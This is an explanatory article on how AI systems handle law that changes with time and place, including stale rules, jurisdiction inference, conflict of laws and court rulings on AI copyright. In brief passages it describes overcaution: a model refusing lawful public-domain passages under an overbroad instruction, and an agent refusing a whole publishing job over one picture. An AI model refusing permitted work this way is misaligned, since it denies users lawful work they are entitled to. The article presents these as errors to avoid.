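# How AI systems should handle legal facts that change with time and jurisdiction

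## Why a legal answer depends on place and date

Whether an act is lawful or a document is valid usually depends on the place and date. Every country has its own laws, as do many states and provinces, and legislatures and courts keep changing them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from text that ends at a date called the training cutoff, but people keep asking them legal questions for months or years afterward.

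*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives language models a German case in which the answer depends on the date. On 10 February 2025 a landlord gives a tenant notice. The tenant cannot find another flat, and on 20 February he emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it did not arrive as a letter signed by hand. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required such an objection in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies, so the tenant is right. If the whole exchange had taken place eight weeks earlier, the landlord would have been right.

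A legal fact, such as "the email is valid", holds for a particular act, jurisdiction (a country, state or other territory with its own law) and date. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with medicine, where a well-supported claim rests on a fairly stable physical reality.

The relevant date is usually the day of the act, regardless of when the question is asked or the trial is held. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court that in 2023 hears a dispute over a guarantee from 2016, five years before China's Civil Code took effect. The older statute may well govern. Even the tenant's case involves several dates (the lease, the notice, the email, a possible trial), and answering it requires knowing which one matters. Prior and colleagues' solution uses the day of the tenant's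 declaration. On that reading, a tenant who received notice in December 2024 and objected by email in January 2025 would also have met the requirement.

In this case, an AI system may have to tell the tenant whether his email counts, or it may be an agent that handles his correspondence and has to decide how to get a valid objection to the landlord. An answer can include a scope statement that gives the jurisdiction and date for which it holds. An agent has to choose what to send, but it can sometimes avoid the doubt, since a signed letter satisfies both versions of section 574b. The relevant dates can also differ. A user may ask about an act from 2017, while an agent acts now, so today's law nearly always applies to what it does.

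AI systems are not at present legal actors with duties of their own, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. One approach they describe is to design systems to follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position, such as copyright law when building a website. The designer then has to decide which jurisdiction's law the system should follow. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions live.

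### Four kinds of legal change

Legal facts go out of date in four ways, which differ mainly in how much warning they give.

The easiest legal change to handle is expiry on a known date, as with copyright. *Winnie-the-Pooh* leaves copyright on different dates in different countries, but anyone who knows the rules can work out those dates decades ahead. A model can therefore use a country's rule and today's date to work out whether the book is still in copyright there, without needing recent news.

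A legislature that amends or repeals a law gives some warning, often weeks or months. The tenant's new rule appeared in Germany's federal law gazette on 29 October 2024 and took effect about nine weeks later. Nobody could have derived it from the old text. A new act also does not always name the provision it displaces. Molfetta and colleagues built a test from EUR-Lex, the European Union's official legal database, using seven kinds of link between documents. These include implicit repeal, express repeal, and links for acts that correct an earlier act, extend its validity or make it obsolete.

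A court can reverse the law on the day it gives judgment. The US Supreme Court did so in June 2022, when it overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling. People may know that a ruling is coming, but they cannot know what the court will decide. A ruling can also change a statute's effect without changing its wording, so a system that only compares old and new statutory texts will miss the change.

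A trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it and renewing the registration, so it may have no fixed end date. Its current status depends on what the owner has done recently. Checking it requires looking at the register, and sometimes at whether the mark is still used in the market.

### The dates in a statute

A legislature enacts a text to make it a statute. The statute enters into force on the day it becomes part of the law in effect, which may be later. A particular duty or ban in it may begin to apply later still. Researchers in legal informatics have long distinguished such dates. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes in its review of that work that LegalRuleML, a format for encoding legal rules, has separate fields for the times of force, efficacy and application.

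These dates can be far apart. The United Kingdom's *Easter Act 1928*, which would fix the date of Easter, has been on the statute book for almost a century, but the government's legislation website still marks it "prospective". The website uses that label for provisions that have never come into force or that have pending changes with no date set.

The German amendment is a more ordinary case but still easy to misread. It is one line in a 35-page statute, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), or Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act. The Act's closing article gives no calendar date for that line. By default the Act takes effect on the first day of the quarter after publication, and the reader has to work out that this means 1 January 2025. Other parts have their own dates, making eleven in all, from 1 January 2024 (backdated) to 1 January 2030. Anyone who asks in December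 2026 whether "the Act" is in force needs to name the article.

The European Union's AI Act shows that a legal date can change after it is published. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, but its duties apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, eight banned since February 2025 and the ninth from December 2026. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment postponed most of them when it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into regulated products, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives 2 August 2028. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.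 A model trained in the spring of 2026 on pages that were accurate at the time would have learned a start date that is now wrong for most of the high-risk duties.

When a situation begins under an old rule and continues under a new one, a transitional provision determines which version applies. Without one, the old law usually still governs earlier events, a principle called non-retroactivity. Huang and colleagues mention exceptions, such as when the newer law fills a gap or better protects people's rights.

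The German Act has opposite transitional rules for leases and invoices. For commercial leases of more than a year, it replaced the requirement of writing with text form; a lease that lacks the required form runs for an indefinite period. Leases that arose before 1 January 2025 stayed under the old version up to and including 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed to change the lease in the meantime, in which case the new version applied from then on. So on any day in 2025, two shops in the same building could be under different versions of the same section. Arnold (2024), in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*, concludes that the new rule covers old leases in full from 2 January 2026. The Act also cut how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, and applied the shorter period to every old invoice whose ten years had not yet run out at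 the end of 2024, with a later start for banks and insurers.

Section 574b has no such provision, so the tenant's case is comparatively simple. The rule on commercial leases is in a separate statute, the Introductory Act to the Civil Code. A model could have both versions of the lease provision and the date of the change, and still answer wrongly because it did not check the Introductory Act.

### Where a model's legal knowledge comes from

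A model can get a legal fact from its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, or from the instructions and other text in its input. It can also use retrieval, which means looking up documents while answering and adding them to the input.

A model's weights contain little or nothing about legal changes made after its training cutoff, except those already announced. The tenant's rule changed close to the cutoff that Prior and colleagues used, 1 November 2024. The gazette had published the amendment three days earlier, so nearly everything written about tenants' objections by then presumably still described the old rule. They asked two models 115 questions about amendments of this kind. Without looking anything up, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question. Many of the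 questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40% is not impressive. The prompt included an instruction to decline when information was lacking, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 did 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Newer models have replaced both, but they have the same gap after their own, later cutoffs.

Models' recall of the law is also patchy for the years before their training cutoff. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best result was about 61%. It rose to 93% when the researchers instead showed the models a version and asked whether it was in force on that date, so recognising the right version is evidently much easier for models than producing it.

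The input can supply today's date, which lets a model work out that a copyright has expired or a transitional period has ended, and estimate roughly how out of date its own knowledge is. The date does not show what a parliament has done in the meantime. A developer or operator can also write law into the instructions, or rules for choosing a jurisdiction, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. For a system that acts, the input is also one place to put rules of conduct, which are a developer's or operator's instructions about what the model should do or refuse, as distinct from the law itself. All of this text can go out of date once it is written, but replacing it is far cheaper than training a new model.

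Retrieval can supply a legal change that is missing from the model's training data and unknown to its operator, provided the collection includes it. When Prior and colleagues supplied statutes filtered by the date of the case, the two models reached fully correct outcomes on 83% to 87% of the post-cutoff questions, compared with 47% and 63% when they used general web search. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports a finding by Cymbler and colleagues that a collection holding only current texts returns the wrong version for an older case. Retrieved documents can also mislead a model. Molfetta and colleagues altered effective dates, territorial limits and other details in the legal texts they supplied, and found that models tended to follow the false text over their prior knowledge. Larger models were more prone to this.

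### Five errors

A model applies a *stale rule* when it keeps using a rule that was correct before the law changed. In the tenant's case, the model tells him that his email is invalid. An agent using the same rule would post a signed letter, which costs a stamp but does no harm. If the law had become stricter instead, an agent following the old rule would break the law.

*Recency bias* is the tendency to apply newer law to a case that older law governs. In another of Prior and colleagues' questions, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap has since risen to €1.5 million, so a model that uses the current text would wrongly hold the auditor liable for the full loss. This error mostly affects answers to users, since a system's own actions happen in the present.

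The evidence is not entirely consistent on how often models cite current law when older law governs. Huang and colleagues tested nine models on Chinese judgments from around the introduction of the Civil Code. All nine scored above 70% where the new code governed and below 25% where the older statutes did. Citing the new code in place of the old law accounted for 69% to 94% of the models' weighted errors. The same models did well when asked directly about the versions of the law and the transitional rules. Prior and colleagues found that models did clearly better on recent questions only when they had web search, and call their evidence mixed. But they compared older questions with more recent ones, and both groups required superseded law. Huang and colleagues' study is the better test of the bias, at least for Chinese civil law, because it counted the substitutions directly.

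An answer has the *wrong jurisdiction* when it relies on the law of a place that does not govern the question. For example, a tenant in Vienna writes in German, and the model answers from the German Civil Code. The answer could describe section 574b of that code accurately and still be useless in Austria, where the code does not apply.

An *overbroad rule* forbids lawful acts along with the unlawful ones it was written to prevent. For example, an operator who wants to avoid copyright infringement might tell a model never to reproduce passages from novels. The model will then also refuse to reproduce passages from novels in the public domain, meaning those that copyright does not protect in the jurisdiction concerned. This error comes from the instruction and can occur even when the model knows the law.

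The last error is permitting what the law forbids. In another question from Prior and colleagues, set on 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty, but the officer deliberately does not ask for an order. The officer's order was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order such a sample themselves for certain traffic offences, so a model that applies the current provision will approve what the officer did. Recency bias causes the error here, but a stale rule or the wrong jurisdiction can cause it just as easily. If the model is an agent deciding its own next step, it may then do what the law forbids.

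## Finding out which country or state a question concerns

People with a legal question often leave out the country because it is obvious to them. The system then has to work out which country the question concerns, which may not be the one the user is in. If a woman in Toronto asks how much notice her father's landlord in Lisbon must give him, she needs Portuguese law. If she asks about her own income tax, it matters that she lives in Toronto. Some cases have links to more than one country, and choosing between their laws is a separate problem.

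Naming the country may also not be specific enough. In Australia, a federal statute covers most employment questions, but each state has its own tenancy law. In 2020, New York City enacted its own law against stores refusing cash. A system therefore needs to know roughly which level of government makes the rule before it can tell whether "Australia" or "New York" is precise enough.

### Clues to the place

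The most reliable clue is where the user says the flat, job or accident in question is. If a British woman says that her employer in Dubai has kept her passport, the location of the job points to the United Arab Emirates rather than Britain. Stated locations also go out of date. An assistant may remember from March that a user lives in Berlin, but the user may have moved by October.

Names of agencies and official forms are nearly as good. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, counted a mention of the IRS or HMRC, the American and British tax authorities, as enough to tie a chatbot's answer to a country. A mention of HMRC may not settle which rule applies, however, since HMRC also collects income tax in Scotland, which sets its own rates on earnings. Users also borrow foreign terms. Someone arrested in Canada may ask about "Miranda rights" because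 they learned the term from American television.

Currency only partly narrows down the country. The United States, Canada, Australia and Singapore all use dollars, and about twenty countries use the euro. A remote worker may also quote a salary in a foreign employer's currency.

A service may also have the user's account region and network address. The account region usually records where someone signed up or pays, and people who emigrate often leave it unchanged. The network address shows roughly where a device connects to the internet, but it points to the wrong country when an office routes all its traffic through a head office abroad, or when a traveller's phone connects through its home network. Even a correct location doesn't show whether the question concerns somewhere else, such as the country where the user's father lives or where the user got a speeding fine on holiday.

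Language is the weakest of these clues. German is an official language in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and Spanish in some twenty countries. Immigrants and international students often ask in their first language about the country they now live in, as Wang and Suresh point out. They may also be the least able to notice that an answer describes the wrong country's rules. Language can still help when combined with other clues. A question in German about rent in euros probably does not concern Switzerland, though it could easily concern Austria.

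### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh tested how models respond when a prompt's language is almost the only clue to the country it concerns. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters that countries regulate differently, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

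Seven models answered the questions. Four came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat and two Qwen models). The researchers ran each model with no system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model), with one that asked for a direct and concise answer from "a helpful assistant", and with one that demanded a single best answer. An annotator who could not see which model had written which answer labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose framework it mainly described.

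The table pools the results over all seven models, in rounded percentages of answers.

| Language and system prompt | US law | Chinese law | Another single place | Several places | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| English, helpful | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| English, one answer only | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Chinese, none | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Chinese, helpful | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
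| Chinese, one answer only | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When the models were not told to give one answer, most of their English answers compared several countries or stayed general, and about a quarter gave US law. About half of their Chinese answers gave Chinese law. Telling the models to give one answer raised the share that assumed US law in English to 74.5%, but the share that assumed Chinese law in Chinese hardly changed, at 53.3%. An operator who adds such an instruction to keep replies short may get a system that picks a country without telling the user.

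The language of the question affected which country's law the models gave much more than the developer's home country did. Across all three system prompts, the American models gave US law in only 0.7% of their answers to questions in Chinese, and the Chinese models gave Chinese law in 3.3% of their answers to questions in English. All seven models showed the same tendency under every system prompt, but to different degrees. GPT-5.4 gave US law for 25% of questions in English, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54%.

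These figures show what the models assumed, but how often the assumption would be wrong depends on who is asking. Most people who ask about the minimum wage in Chinese presumably want Chinese law, though this is a much worse guess on a service that people in mainland China cannot officially use.

The Chinese prompts may also have contained clues to the jurisdiction. They were in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one named "administrative reconsideration", a procedure that has its own statute in China. Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language, because the translated wording differs and companies may add hidden instructions to their models. Their prompts were also bare phrases, whereas real users tend to give more context and can answer a follow-up question. One person labelled the full set of answers,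 though a second agreed on 125 of the 150 that both labelled.

The study did not measure harm to users, but the error also occurs outside the laboratory. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI tax guidance that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real users' questions, few of them legal, and found an unwarranted American framing in about 9% of answers. Web search did not reduce this framing overall.

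### The right place but the wrong law

A system that knows which place a question concerns can still get the law there wrong. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed signs of where each problem came from and then set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In late 2024 they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for an answer, the legal provision that supported it and a summary of that provision. They ran every question ten times and kept the most frequent response, and two lawyers looked up the provisions.

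The reference or the summary was wrong in 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. For major errors alone, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%.

The models usually named a real statute but got the section or its contents wrong. They almost never invented a whole statute. Some of these errors were small. In one response about a Californian tenant's deposit, the model gave the correct limit of 21 days but cited paragraph (g)(1) of the section instead of (h)(1). The rule was at (g)(1) in earlier versions of the section, so the reference was probably out of date rather than invented. Other errors made the reference useless. In a response about a defendant in Sydney who flees before trial, a model cited a provision about offenders who challenge the revocation of their parole.

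In the responses for Sydney, the models did much worse on state law than on federal law. Of the responses that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act, 39% were wrong, and all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales were wrong. Curran and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because fewer web pages discuss their law. New South Wales has about 8 million people, compared with about 39 million in California. How a place organises its law may also matter. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, so the responses for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London.

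Newer models have replaced all three and presumably make fewer such errors. The difference between places is still a reason not to assume that a system will be as accurate on the law in Sydney as it was in tests on Californian law. Curran and colleagues also found that the more often a model repeated a response word for word over the ten runs, the less likely that response was to be wrong, so variation between runs can serve as a warning sign.

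New York City's official business chatbot gave wrong answers about the law even though the place was known. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that it replied that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

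Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a notice telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot if it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

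The chatbot was still unreliable almost two years later. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked it about disposing of business waste. It replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change a reply.

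The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors objected that the office had left some questions out of its count, and they put accuracy for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

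### Whether to ask or assume

When a question doesn't name a country or state, a system can ask for it, assume one and say so, answer for several places, or stay general. Suppose someone asks in German, without naming a country, whether an email is enough to object to a landlord's notice. The system could ask where the flat is. It could give the German rule and state at the start that the answer applies only to Germany. It could give the rules for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Or it could explain that some countries require a signed letter and suggest sending one to be safe.

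An AI system can answer for each possible place when there are two or three, but an answer covering all fifty American states would be unreadable. A general answer avoids stating the wrong country's rule but often doesn't help the user. It is more useful when one course of action is safe in every relevant place, as a signed letter may be here. In most other cases, the system must either ask which place the question concerns or assume one.

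Whether the system should assume a place or ask the user depends on how likely the assumption is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the assumed place is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the loss from asking. The expected loss from assuming is (1 − *p*) × *L*. The loss from asking is *c*, if the user replies and the system then answers correctly. So asking is better when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

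In a made-up example, a system's assumption about the place is right 80% of the time, a wrong answer causes a loss of 20, and asking a question causes a loss of 1. Assuming has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the system should ask. If a wrong answer causes a loss of only 3, the expected loss from assuming is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the system should state its assumption and answer. At 80%, the two options are equal when a wrong answer causes a loss of 5. If a wrong answer causes a loss of 20, assuming is better only when the system is more than 95% sure of the place.

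The first of those results changes if users can correct a wrong assumption. Suppose an uncorrected wrong answer carries a loss of 20, but 90% of the users who get a wrong answer notice the wrong country and correct it, which carries a loss of 1. The expected loss from assuming falls to 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.58, which is less than the loss from asking. If only half notice, the expected loss from assuming is 2.1, and asking is better again.

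*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of comparison, though not for law. The system lists a few things the user might mean and gives each a weight. Then it simulates the user's reply to a possible question, estimates how good the final response would be and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once. On a test of household tasks such as cooking, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It also asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model.

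Under this method, a clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change the response. An AI system therefore has no reason to ask which country a legal question concerns when every plausible country has the same rule.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared a setting in which the first answer was final with one in which the user could correct it. Their method asked fewer questions when the user could correct the answer, while the other methods asked more. In their tests, standard reasoning models asked for very little clarification at higher reasoning settings, so giving a model more time to think will not necessarily make it ask which country a question concerns.

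The simulated users in these tests could tell when an answer did not fit what they meant. A real tenant may be unable to recognise a rule from the wrong country, but he knows where his flat is, so he can check a scope statement. If an answer begins "This applies to a flat in Germany", a reader in Vienna can object at once. The notice on New York's chatbot warned that answers might be inaccurate but gave readers no way to tell which ones.

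Wang and Suresh recommend that when an answer covers a single country and the user hasn't named one, it should begin by stating which country it covers. Where the rule is local, the statement should also name the state or city. They have not tested how many users would notice the statement and correct a mistake, and the calculation above depends heavily on that number.

Assuming a jurisdiction is riskier for an agent, because the user may not see the mistake until after the agent has filed a document or made a payment. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour (2025) instruct its models to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the burden of asking. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow such guidelines, reproduces a version that mentions actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction. Under that version, the model should attempt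 the task and state what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. People also have to choose between acting and asking in conversation, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models that choice with expected regret, which is how much worse someone can expect to do by acting now than by knowing the answer first.

### Privacy and repeated questions

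An AI system that infers the user's location doesn't have to ask for it, but people may not expect a chatbot to look up where they are. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists location data and online identifiers among the information that can identify a person. Location can also make a question more sensitive. American states have been free to ban abortion since the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, so a question about ending a pregnancy may put someone at more risk if a record links it to a state.

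Guessing from a user's name or dialect is worse, because it comes close to guessing their ethnicity and will often be wrong for migrants. Ceron and colleagues mention the risk of profiling users from limited or implicit cues.

There is still a case for using the network address, because the service needs it anyway to deliver the reply, and users who do not know that the law varies by state will not think to mention theirs. The objection is much weaker if the system works out only the country or state, tells the user what it assumed and does not store the result. For a sensitive question, answering for several places may be better, since users can find the part that applies to them without revealing where they live.

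Asking the user avoids having to infer the jurisdiction, but answering takes effort. The guideline in *SpecEval* warns that trivial questions may waste "time and cognitive bandwidth", and suggests stating an assumption that the user can correct. Wang and Suresh add that frequent questions may be hardest on newcomers and others who do not know the local terms. A user who doesn't know which jurisdiction applies can usually say which country the flat is in, so the system should ask that.

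Asking also takes less effort per question when one reply serves several questions. In the example where a wrong answer has a loss of 3, assuming the jurisdiction has an expected loss of 0.6 per question. Over ten questions about the same flat, that adds up to 6, while asking once at the start has a loss of 1. The system should attach the reply to the flat rather than to the user, because the user's next question may be about a parent's pension in another country.

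People also differ in how many questions they are willing to answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training assistants to work within the effort users choose to spend. A legal assistant trained this way could give someone who is curious a quick answer with a stated assumption, and ask more questions of someone preparing a court filing.

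## Deciding whose law governs when several could apply

A single question can have links to several countries. Suppose a woman from Munich is skiing in Austria and hits a man who lives in the Netherlands. Back home, she asks a chatbot whether she owes him anything. The governing law, meaning the law that decides the claim, is Austrian. If the man lived in Germany too, German law would normally govern.

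Lawyers call the rules for choosing the governing law "conflict of laws" or "private international law". Each country has its own set, although nearly all European Union members share theirs.

### Which links count

An AI system may know where an act took place, where it had effects, where the people involved live, where the servers are and where the developer is based. Which of these facts are relevant depends on the kind of legal question.

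For accidents and similar harm, EU courts start with the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the careless act happened elsewhere. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law takes priority. A court can depart from either rule when the case is clearly more closely connected with another country. Courts in many American states instead weigh all the connections and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which makes the result harder to predict.

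The parties to a contract can usually choose which law governs it, and most websites' terms include such a choice. Consumers keep some protection whatever the terms say. If a shopper who lives in Warsaw buys shoes from an Italian shop that advertises in Poland, and the terms name Italian law, she can still rely on the Polish consumer rules that no contract can remove. This protection depends on her habitual residence, where she ordinarily lives, so it applies even if she orders the shoes on holiday in Greece.

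In criminal law and regulation, often no single law governs. Each state decides how far its own bans and duties reach, so several states' rules can apply to the same act. For example, a Canadian company that offers goods to people in the EU may have to follow both Canadian privacy law and the EU's data protection regulation, and an agent working for that company would then have to satisfy both.

Server location rarely matters for accidents or contracts, but it can matter a great deal for copyright because copying happens on servers.

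Some evidence suggests that models can apply rules of this kind. Eric Posner, a law professor, and his collaborators compared AI models with human judges on several cases, including a complex one about choice of law. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the human judges reached inconsistent results in that case and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. In a war crimes case, how sympathetic the defendant was somewhat influenced the human judges but not the AI, which Posner said "simply followed the law". However, a judge starts with a file that describes the relevant facts, while a chatbot may first have to find out that the other skier lives in the Netherlands.

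### Why copyright and trademark claims follow the country of protection

Under a separate rule for copyright and trademarks, a court judges a claim by the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. If a photographer wants to stop copying in both Germany and the United States, German law decides whether the copying in Germany infringes, and American law decides the same question for the copying in the United States. In the EU, this rule is in Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, and the parties cannot agree to use a different law.

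Each state grants copyrights and trademarks for its own territory only. An author owns separate national copyrights, which can differ in length and in their exceptions. A trademark registration covers the territory of the office that issued it, so unrelated companies can own the same name in different countries. Burger King's restaurants in Australia are called Hungry Jack's because another business already held the name there. If the law of the owner's home country applied everywhere, a publisher in Lisbon would need to know the copyright law of every author's country before printing anything in Portugal.

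A Munich court applied this rule to an AI company in July 2026. Suno, an American company, had trained its AI music generator in the United States. It was sued by GEMA, which manages music rights for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany. *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that the court applied American copyright law to the training and German copyright law to the copies in the model and its output in Germany. The court spent 31 of the judgment's 137 pages on American law, and found that fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, did not cover what Suno had done. It used German law to decide whether GEMA's contracts entitled it to represent the authors.

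Whether a court can hear a case is a separate question from whose law it applies. A German court would not normally hear a claim against an American company over acts in America. The Munich court did so by relying on a German provision that only collecting societies such as GEMA can use, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Conflict of Laws' *Muscles from Munich* (2026), written the day after the hearing, treated the court's power to hear the American claims as the main obstacle and took for granted that American law would govern them. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the result as German copyright liability for training outside the EU, which is easy to misread because the German court applied American law to the training.

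### Publishing a book from Canada

Suppose a person in Canada asks an agent to publish an illustrated book on a website that sells to customers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The text is an old novel, the pictures are by several later artists, and the cover shows the name of a well-known character. No single answer settles whether the whole job is legal, so the agent should first split it into separate acts and find which law governs each.

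| Act | Where it happens | Law for copyright or trademark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text and pictures into a file | Canada, or wherever the agent's servers are | Canadian law, or the law of the servers' country |
| Storing the file for sale | The country of the website's servers | That country's law |
| Printing copies | The printer's country | That country's law |
| Offering and selling to American readers | United States | US law |
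| Offering and selling to British readers | United Kingdom | UK law |
| Putting the character's name on the cover | Each country of sale | Each country's trademark law |

The user's location matters only for the first act, and perhaps not even for that one if the agent runs on a server in Oregon.

The agent then has to decide which countries the website sells to. Courts tend to ask whether the seller is targeting buyers in a country, and they look at signs such as delivery options and prices in the local currency. Being able to open the page there is not usually enough to bring a sale under that country's law. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that Amazon's American website had targeted British shoppers, partly because it showed them which goods would ship to Britain. The agent can often settle the question in advance by choosing which countries to sell the book in.

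Next, the agent checks the text, each picture and the name under each law on the list. Suppose it finds that one picture is in the public domain in Canada and the United States but still under copyright in the United Kingdom. The agent could sell the full book to American readers. For British readers, it could leave out the picture, get permission to use it, or not sell the book. If it refused the whole job because of that picture, it would be applying British law to sales in America.

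Contracts bring in further laws. The website's terms may choose Washington State law for payment disputes, but that choice cannot make an infringing sale in London lawful. If an illustrator has given permission, the law governing the licence helps determine what the permission covers. A British reader whose copy arrives damaged may be able to rely on British consumer law.

Before publishing, the agent should tell the user what it found for each country in terms the user can act on, such as "You can sell this edition in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, because of the picture on page 40."

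### Whether a trained model contains copies

The model behind the agent may itself contain copies of copyrighted books, songs or pictures from its training. If it does, storing or distributing the model may count as copying in every country where that happens. Courts in London and Munich, ruling a week apart in November 2025, disagreed on whether a model contains such copies.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model from the British company Stability AI that makes pictures from text. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of training the model on millions of those photographs without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

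Getty could still base a claim on the training done abroad. UK law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. The term covers an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales accepted that such an article can be purely electronic. But she held that it must be a copy, meaning it must have contained the work at some point, if only briefly. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures. The model was therefore not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied pictures to train it.

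In case she was wrong about that, the judge also considered where the model was. Users in the United Kingdom had downloaded some versions, perhaps millions of times, and she held that a download counts as an import. Using the model through Stability's online service did not count as one, because the servers were abroad and no copy of the model reached the user. Whether this rule covers a model could therefore depend on how a company supplies it.

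Getty won a limited victory on trademarks because some generated pictures included its watermarks. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes that the judge held Stability responsible for this rather than the users who typed the prompts. It adds that it is still unsettled in UK law whether training a model on protected works without a licence is infringement.

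In Munich, GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' output and concluded that the models had memorised them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, according to PwC's *LG München*. The lyrics existed in the model only as probability values, but this still counted as reproduction because EU law covers reproduction in any manner and form. The court held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, covered assembling the training data but not training the model itself, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

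The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The London judge did not have to decide whether the model had memorised anything, because Getty did not claim that it had. Under her test, a model that contained a whole song might well be an infringing copy. The Munich court had evidence that the model had output lyrics. The two courts also applied different provisions to different kinds of model.

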